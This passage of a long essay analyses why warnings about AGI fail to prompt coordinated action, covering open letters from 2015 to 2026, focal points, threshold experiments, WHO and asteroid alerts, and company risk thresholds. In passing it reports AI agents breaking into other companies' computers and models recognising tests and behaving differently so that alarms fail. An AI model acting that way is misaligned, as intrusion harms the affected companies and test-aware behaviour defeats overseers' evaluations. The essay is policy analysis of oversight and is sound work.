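Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general rule that everybody in a crowd of 100 joins only if, for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. In the altered crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the riot stops at one person. They also describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Everyone is keen to join and needs only one other person to go first, but nobody does. So a silent profession may consist entirely of people who would speak up if one colleague did.

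Signing a letter works similarly. Someone who wants to see fifty respected names first will refuse if the organiser asks too early, and a gap among the lowest thresholds can stop the whole effort. In practice, a gap matters less than in the riot example because people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person some chance of acting too early or failing to act. In the less noisy of their two main versions, someone with threshold 2 who sees one person acting joins with probability 1/(1 + e^0.2), or 45%, so small gaps rarely stop a cascade.

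Organisers can also collect names privately and publish them together, so that nobody has to be the first to sign publicly.

### Research priorities and a pause

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter recommending research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The letter gave no date for AGI and did not mention extinction, so people could sign it without being alarmed. It helped bring in money, including $10 million that Musk gave the institute within days, and by the summer the institute had chosen 37 research teams to fund.

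The institute's letter of 22 March 2023 was much more demanding. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

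Whether people signed this letter was a poor guide to what they thought about AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, doubted that AGI was near but signed because he worried about the harm that unreliable chatbots could do. Yudkowsky, who was far more alarmed, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Some signatures in the first days were false, including that of LeCun, who had to state publicly that he disagreed with the letter's premise.

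### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in the preface that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was "meant to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take them seriously.

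More than 350 people at first signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some industry leaders had previously voiced their concerns only in private, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, which summarises a New York Times report. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said he had kept the text short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, noted that no Meta executive had signed.

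Geoffrey Hinton was the first signatory of the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. He was very worried about AI, but had signed neither of two open letters about it published earlier that spring, one of which called for a pause. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google publicly until he had left his job there. He had also stopped thinking that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

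The statement achieved the aim stated in its preface. Four months later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted its one sentence to the European Parliament. But the sentence describes a risk without giving a date, so someone who expected AGI in sixty years and gave it a 2% chance of killing everyone could honestly sign. The statement made worry about extinction respectable, but readers could not tell from it whether the signatories thought AGI was near.

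In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the list passed 100,000 names within months. The three company heads who had signed the 2023 statement calling AI a possible cause of extinction did not sign this one.

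### The employees' letter

Many of the people who build AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026). They said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to slow that progress deliberately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", so the employees were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

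SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first evening. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Most signatories had therefore signed by the end of the first day, and probably before the letter was made public. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

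This is much closer to a consensus alarm than the 2023 sentence. It concerns the near future, the signatories know the technology first-hand, and they could see one another's names. Some went further in personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist at Meta AI, wrote that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. But only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories left a comment, and the others had not agreed to what Zhao wrote. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, but in vaguer terms, writing that the need to slow down may arise "at some point in the future" (as reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

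A list of signatories leaves out people who declined to sign and people who were never asked, so more than a thousand worried employees could be most of their profession or a small part of it. Surveys can measure that share, and they show that researchers still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Public letters can make disagreement common knowledge, as well as agreement. Willison set the letter beside another from the same month that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

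The employees blamed competition for the lack of restraint, which Axios described as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the earlier example, Ana and Ben each gained 1 if both halted a risky project, and each would stop if confident that the other would. Suppose instead that either of them gains 2 by carrying on while the other halts, because that person wins the race. Each will then carry on even if certain that the other will stop, so a public statement that makes the danger common knowledge doesn't help them.

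A penalty can make halting together worthwhile again if Ana expects to lose more than 1 by breaking an agreement that Ben keeps. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2. Ana and Ben then face a coordination problem again, where shared expectations matter. This is why the employees asked for technical and governance tools as well as for agreement.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

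On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title as the letter. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He wanted the companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up, and he proposed three steps:

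- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with nearly the access of an employee. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* mentions desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on pace, with waivers from competition law where necessary.
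- Governments would extend the arrangement to the whole world, including China.

Altman agreed the same day "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He added a day later that companies need not wait for a competition waiver or new laws before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Musk wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology. Mark Zuckerberg was the exception, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointing out that Meta had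 delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported.

These men run rival companies and answered one another in public, so each now knows that the others have said this. They said less about what would follow. Only Anthropic and OpenAI promised anything specific, which was inspection, and nobody specified a speed.

Executives could voice concern freely among themselves, but those who spoke first in public also risked ridicule from the government whose help they wanted. President Trump dismissed the idea of slowing down, and on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to the blogger Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. Grech wrote three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended their position since.

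On 28 September Hinton and Bengio published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Their more than twenty co-authors included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Exame reported that some of their extrapolations, which they called tentative, showed AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Another letter followed in October, signed by 463 experts from 34 countries. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, the signatories wanted developers to keep models that can hack disconnected from outside networks by default, and an international body to set standards and record escapes. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a November post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the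 next year would matter greatly.

### Length, names and dates

The record supports only part of the natural expectation that shorter statements attract more signatories and include less about timing.

| Text | Names | What it contains about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | more than 8,000 in time | AI's effect on society will probably grow |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | more than 30,000 in time | AI is becoming competitive with people at general tasks |
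| Extinction statement, May 2023 | more than 350 at launch | nothing |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | more than 100,000 in time | companies aim to build it in the coming decade |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | companies think they could be close to automating AI research |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | more than 20 | AI may automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 |

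The pause letter ran to several paragraphs and collected far more names than the one-sentence extinction statement that followed it, mostly because anybody could sign the letter, while the statement was for experts and public figures. The statement's brevity brought in people who would not otherwise have signed the same document, such as the heads of three competing laboratories.

The only text that gives a year has the fewest names, and the year comes from an extrapolation labelled tentative in the text. The dates and near-dates in *Pacing the Frontier* and the superintelligence statement describe what companies believe or intend, so people could sign without making their own forecasts. As far as these texts show, experts have publicly agreed that AI is dangerous and, to some extent, that it is speeding up, but they have not agreed on how much time is left.

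### Publicity, profit and dissent

Critics have often called such statements staged, and this is accurate, because organisers collect names in advance and time the release for the press. But a planned event can create common knowledge just as effectively as a spontaneous one, and fire alarms are also installed on purpose. Staging becomes a serious objection if the signatories don't mean what they sign.

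That suspicion falls mainly on the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He also notes that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to go public and talking of a $30 trillion market, and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. David Sacks, an investor on the opposite side of politics who feared regulation more than the lack of it, also questioned Amodei's motives.

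One way to judge a statement's sincerity is to consider what the speaker gives up by making it. Suppose that 90% of sincerely worried company heads would endorse a slowdown, and so would 80% of those who only wanted good publicity. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that a company head is sincere by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so it is very weak evidence. If 60% of the sincere and 10% of the others would let outsiders inspect their laboratories, doing so multiplies the odds by 6. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei's evaluators deserve more attention than Musk's three words. Altman told Fortune on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because safety concerns made it "ill-advised". That seems like a sacrifice too, although a company can have several reasons for postponing a sale.

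Profit can't explain every expert's warnings. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in the week of Amodei's essay because he thought AI companies put competition ahead of safety. The scientists who signed in October shared Karpf's complaint that voluntary commitments are inadequate. This suggests that they all believe in the danger, though it doesn't show that they are right about it.

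LeCun, who had signed the mild letter of 2015, declined to sign the appeal of October 2026. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, he attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering errors and denied that they showed an existential threat. His position is closer to the signatories' than it seems, because better containment is an engineering remedy that someone could support for his reasons. Experts do disagree about AGI. LeCun thinks that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and in September 2026 Marcus was still disputing claims that OpenAI's newest model was an AGI. A handful of dissenters doesn't prevent consensus alarm, which requires only that most people agree, but it does give anyone who would rather not act a respected expert to cite.

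### Whether agreement among experts persuades people

Most psychological research on how people respond to expert consensus concerns climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their roughly 10,500 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing it. Those participants then estimated scientific agreement more accurately and became slightly more convinced and more worried, but their support for public action did not increase. Experts are nowhere near 97% agreement about the dangers of AI, so an honest message about their views would probably have less effect.

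When the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an influential critique of language models, objected that it drew attention to imaginary dangers and away from present ones, such as the exploitation of workers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. This answers the objection for individual readers, but parliaments have limited time and may respond differently.

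Both experiments measured what people believed after reading something alone, but a signed statement is meant to change what they think *others* believe. To test that effect, a researcher would have to show the list to engineers, some in private and some together, and then ask each what their colleagues would now support.

### The company heads and the forecast of 2017

Yudkowsky expected that when AGI was almost finished, prestigious heads of AI research groups would still be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry about extinction. In September 2026, one of them published an article warning against going too fast, and the heads of three rival companies supported him. Unless they change their minds again, the forecast was wrong about most of the people it described.

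Yudkowsky had pictured a profession led by sceptics who would stay sceptical, but several people who were already worried founded or took over the leading companies. Few of these men needed an event to alarm them. Altman and Musk had both publicly warned about superhuman AI before *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* appeared, and Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter. The essay cited a 2016 paper to show that useful safety work was already possible. That paper's authors included Amodei, Schulman and Chris Olah, who all signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026.

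They also kept building AI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share sale and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. The 2017 essay attributes inaction largely to the fear of looking foolish. But by the autumn of 2026 the heads of these companies had admitted their fears about AI in front of one another, and their stated reason for not slowing down alone was that their competitors might not follow.

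## Alarm points agreed in advance, 2023 to 2026

Companies that won't slow down alone could agree in advance on a signal and how to respond to it. Grace doubted that people need a fire alarm to act on a danger, but she described one way an alarm might help. A person in a smoky room has to judge how likely a fire is and how much risk justifies leaving, and the second judgement is especially likely to attract criticism. An alarm combines the two judgements into a single instruction, so nobody in the room has to defend either.

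An agreed alarm point would do the same for AI. The people who set one have to decide which observation will count, who will announce it, what action will follow, and when the agreement will lapse or be reviewed.

### Finding the same line

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York on a given day if they could not arrange a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than 11:40, except that each person expects the other to think of it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) Schelling used such focal points to explain tacit limits in war. Two armies can both refrain from using poison gas without discussing it, but if they tried to allow only a little, each would have to guess how much the other would tolerate.

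By this reasoning, a good alarm point for AI is conspicuous and hard to fudge. "An AI system copied itself onto another company's computers without permission" might work. A score of 83% on some test would be a poor choice, because nobody could explain why the threshold should be 83% rather than 81%.

Climate experiments show that a clear threshold can help groups cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips. A student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15 from a separate €20 fund. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

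When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. More than half of the students bought exactly 15 chips, an equal share, which the researchers call "the obvious focal point". In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, the average group bought 77 chips, and every group suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

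Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the range of possible thresholds. The results for the widest range and for the known threshold match the 2012 results so closely that both sets probably come from the same groups, which means the 2014 results are not a separate confirmation.

| Threshold | Groups (of ten) that made themselves safe | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
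|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation collapses between the second row and the third, as simple arithmetic predicts. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 comes back. If the range is ten chips wide and the group has reached its lower end, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, more than the chip costs. If the range is twenty chips wide, the chip cuts the chance by only 5 points and is worth €0.75, less than it costs. The two are equal when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. In narrower ranges, a student who trusts the others does best by contributing. In wider ones, each student does best by letting the others pay, even though the group would be better off if everyone bought the maximum.

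The danger threshold for AI is much more like the last row than the first. Nobody knows which model, if any, will be the first that people cannot control, and estimates differ by decades. Companies cannot turn the last row into the first just by agreeing on a line.

Suppose a group facing the range of 100 to 200 agrees to treat 150 as the threshold, and everyone plans to buy 15 chips. A student who secretly skips the five expensive ones saves €4.75 but raises the chance of the loss by five percentage points, at an expected cost of €0.75. The student gains €4 on average by cheating, because missing the agreed threshold does not in itself trigger the loss. A fine of more than €4 would remove that incentive. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties of this kind and cite the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Without penalties, an agreed threshold is enough only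 when everyone wants to stop if the others stop.

A late warning can still help if it is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 40 groups of six play a similar game over ten rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these learned halfway through that the range had narrowed.

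At a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups that knew the threshold would have been safe, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised the share only to 40%. Narrowing the range to $108–132 raised the share to 70%, though with ten groups in each condition the difference from 30% could be chance. Total contributions after the narrower warning did rise by more than chance would explain, but only two of those ten groups paid the $132 ($22 per member) that would have made them completely safe.

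### A virus and an asteroid

In January 2020 the World Health Organization had the kind of formal alarm that the AI field lacks. Under rules that its members adopted in 2005, the director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. The committee was divided over the new coronavirus when it met on 22 and 23 January. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency that day. At that point there were 98 confirmed cases and no deaths outside China.

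The alarm was public, official and early, but most governments did little for a month. Many restricted travel from China, against WHO advice, but few used February to prepare mass testing or stock up on protective equipment. The independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments acted only in March, when Italy's hospitals were overflowing and the WHO had begun calling the outbreak a "pandemic", a term with no legal meaning in its rules.

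The WHO's declaration alerted governments to an emergency, but they were free to ignore its recommendations. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, a month before the declaration. Its plan and experience seem to have mattered more than the declaration. The WHO's members have since added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". That may help if governments ignored the old level because it sounded too mild, but not if they did not know what to do.

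Astronomers had an easier time with an asteroid because two international groups, a warning network and a space mission planning group, had already agreed on what to do about objects that might hit Earth. The warning network notifies the world if an object more than about 10 metres across has a more than 1% chance of impact. The planning group starts to consider missions if the object is also larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, was probably 40 to 90 metres across and might have hit Earth in December 2032. Its estimated chance of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and the network issued its notice two days later. The planning group took up the case in early February, and astronomers arranged time on the James Webb Space Telescope.

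NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% within a week. The drop caused no scandal about a false alarm, because astronomers had explained from the start that the estimate would probably rise and then fall. As observations narrow the range of possible paths, Earth at first takes up a larger share of that range, so the probability rises. Usually Earth then falls outside the range, and the probability drops to almost nothing.

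By design, nearly all alerts from a rule that triggers at a 1% chance of an asteroid impact will be false alarms. That is acceptable because the first response takes only some meetings and telescope time. Several centres also calculate the orbit independently, using the same physics, and none of them gains anything if the asteroid keeps approaching. By contrast, no equation gives the chance that AGI is near, and the people with the best data own the companies developing it, so they stand to gain if development continues.

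### How often an AGI alarm would be right

Suppose AGI is near in 10 of 100 years much like the present one. An indicator rings in 80% of those 10 years and in 10% of the other 90. It therefore rings correctly in 8 years and falsely in 9, so it is right 8 of the 17 times it rings, or 47%.

Such an indicator is quite informative. When it goes off, the chance that AGI is near rises from 10% to 47%, and when it doesn't, the chance falls to about 2.4%. But anyone who dislikes the conclusion can truthfully object that when the alarm goes off, it is wrong more often than right.

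Whether to act at 47% depends on how much harm the action does. Acting is worthwhile on average if the benefit in the 8 real cases outweighs the harm in the 9 false ones, so the benefit of acting in time has to be more than 9/8 of the harm of acting on a false alarm. Extra testing easily meets this condition if one takes the danger at all seriously. A year without new models might meet it too, but the company that loses the year will want much better odds than the public does.

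False alarms are rarer if people act only when two such indicators go off together. If the indicators err independently, both go off in 6.4 of the years when AGI is near and in 0.9 of the other years. The double alarm is then right 88% of the time, but it misses more than a third of the years when AGI is near. Independence is doubtful, though, because one impressive model can set off every indicator at once.

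The chance of a false alarm also grows over time. If it is 10% in each uneventful year, the chance of at least one false alarm in five such years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The research on evacuations found that people learn to stay at their desks after false alarms.

The larger problem is that nobody knows any of these percentages. Astronomers can check their methods against thousands of asteroids, but there is no generally agreed case of AGI arriving, so there is no record of which indicators were triggered beforehand.

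### Promises to act if a capability appears

An if-then commitment addresses one dangerous ability at a time, so people can agree to it without agreeing on whether AGI is near. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example was that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get it to do so. Someone who expects such a model in thirty years can accept this as readily as someone who expects it next spring, because the commitment requires no action until the ability appears.

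Agreeing on alarm points in advance requires no immediate sacrifice. This is the main attraction of the approach but also a weakness, because such a promise is weak evidence of what whoever made it will do when keeping it becomes difficult.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It sets two thresholds in each area, "High" and then "Critical". Only self-improvement bears directly on how near AGI is, so a model could reach the thresholds in the other areas while AGI is still far away.

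A red line is stricter, since it marks something nobody may do at all. In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Possible red lines listed in the appeal include AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that replicate themselves without human permission. Some of these are good focal points in Schelling's sense, such as "no AI in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon", which leaves little to negotiate.

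The appeal left governments to choose and enforce the lines. It set a deadline, which few of these proposals do, and that makes failure easy to see. On 30 November 2026, a month before the deadline, OpenAI's leaders were still asking the laboratories to agree on where a first limit might be.

### A panel to verify AGI

The only alarm point for AGI itself that had real money attached was in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows it from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI existed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars. According to a report that Willison quotes, a 2023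 agreement instead counted OpenAI's systems as AGI only if they could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors.

That test was measurable, but it measured earnings rather than whether a company had built AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from very good coding tools that nobody would call AGI, or build an AGI and lose money on it.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that, under a new agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This improved on the earlier arrangement, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying it. But the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. Its verdict would have changed the companies' commercial rights, and the announcement included no duty to slow down or tell a government.

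The arrangement lasted six months. Under a deal amended on 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI is not formally required to announce whether it has reached AGI.

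Just over four months later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he thought AGI had arrived: "I think we're there." He left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

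A panel might well have rejected the claim or split over it, but either outcome would have given everyone the same verdict to argue about. The two companies scrapped the procedure for good commercial reasons, since a contract shouldn't depend on a vague word. As a result, nobody was responsible for checking the claim when it was made.

### What companies did at their thresholds

Companies have repeatedly announced that they could not tell whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent the same way that July, and in February 2026 it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

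This is sensible when the response imposes little burden. Whether a model "meaningfully" helps a novice build a weapon is hard to test without running the dangerous experiment, and a rule that required proof would take effect too late. But an alarm that means "we can't rule it out" is less informative than one that means "it has happened". These announcements caused little stir, and the products came out.

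Pausing development would burden a company far more than adding a filter. Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause the development of stronger models if its safeguards could not keep up, but it dropped that promise in the rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

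The company reasonably argued that if a careful laboratory stops and careless ones continue, the world may be no safer. But that was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. By the time it changed the promise, it had much more to lose by pausing, which probably explains more of the change. The change also affects how far other companies can trust such promises. In the earlier example of the two rival laboratories, if Ana can rewrite her promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, Ben should rely on it only while keeping it is easy for her.

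On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company's highest threshold. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and on 3 September it began a limited release. The Next Web reports that business customers in OpenAI's cyber-defence programme got access first, and that both their version and the one planned for paying ChatGPT users blocked the most advanced cyber abilities.

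The company responded to the alarm by slowing work in August, restricting who could use the model, and disabling some of its capabilities. The delay is evidence against the view that voluntary thresholds never bind.

But OpenAI had weakened its rules for "Critical" models before any model reached that level. Under its first framework, of December 2023, a model that still scored Critical after safeguards could not be developed further. The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards strong enough to contain the risk, both during development and on release. That rule permits a rollout two days after the designation if the safeguards work, and OpenAI judges whether they do. The same version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections.

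The designation achieved little as a signal about AGI. It concerned hacking and committed no other company to anything, and customers were using the model by the end of the week.

### A limit measured in perplexity

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed alarm points that would apply to every laboratory. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he expects AI to drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

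Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is usually reported as a logarithm, and lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token (e to the minus that number) is 37% at 0.99, 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50%.

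The climate experiments suggest that groups can cooperate around a narrow range that shows where a catastrophe lies. Pachocki's window is narrow, but it shows where one company expects something new to happen, and he writes that he does not know what.

The measure also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes Anthropic's models look further along. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 80. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first model scores 0.80 per token, while the second scores 0.64 and appears to be past the window. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

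Pachocki himself lists other problems that are harder to fix. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so a rival can't repeat the measurement. Letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a laboratory could stay under the limit and still build a much more powerful system.

do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, notes that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would apply. Sam Altman and Brockman took up the proposal a week later, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They wanted laboratories to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes, they did not say where the first limit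 should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

### What can go wrong with each choice

| Alarm point | Observation | Who announces it | Action | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency | A disease that threatens other countries | The director-general | Recommendations | Regular review |
| Asteroid notice | More than a 1% chance of impact | An international network | Closer observation, then planning | Lapses if the chance falls |
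| Company thresholds | A dangerous ability | The company | Stronger safeguards | The company can rewrite them |
| AGI panel | AGI, as the contract defined it | OpenAI, then the panel | Commercial rights change | Abolished after six months |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Perplexity and other measures | Not settled | Stop until monitoring improves | Replaced by the next limit |

People can argue afterwards about whether a vague alarm point was reached, as happened with Etzioni's canaries, but an exact one can miss the danger or become out of date as engineers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. Tests of behaviour are also less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a problem Pachocki expects to get worse. A model that behaves differently under test could fail to trigger an alarm.

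Whoever announces the alarm should not be the one who loses money when it sounds. Grace remarked that a hypochondriac who wants to be believed is better off with a good pulse oximeter that they didn't build. Company thresholds have the opposite problem, because outsiders have reason to doubt a company every time it reports that all is well if it runs the tests, interprets the results and profits from the release. An outside panel can fix this only if it can start an inquiry without being asked by the company.

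A planned response to an alarm can fail because it is too burdensome to carry out or too weak to help. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its promises to add safeguards, as one would expect given that an unnecessary pause does a company more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. Graduated responses could help, with outside testing at the first warning sign and a joint halt only after several signs indicate the same danger. The joint halt would still need a penalty for companies that continue.

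Expiry gets the least attention, though the people these agreements were supposed to bind chose when most of them weakened or ended. People stop noticing an alarm that never lapses. The WHO's emergency over polio began in 2014 and was still in force more than ten years later. But if a company can change its threshold at any time, the threshold holds only as long as the company wants it to. A fixed term would be better, with six months' notice required before any weakening takes effect. Rivals and governments would then have time to respond before a promise lapsed.

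## Milestones passed and forecasters who still disagree, 2022 to 2026

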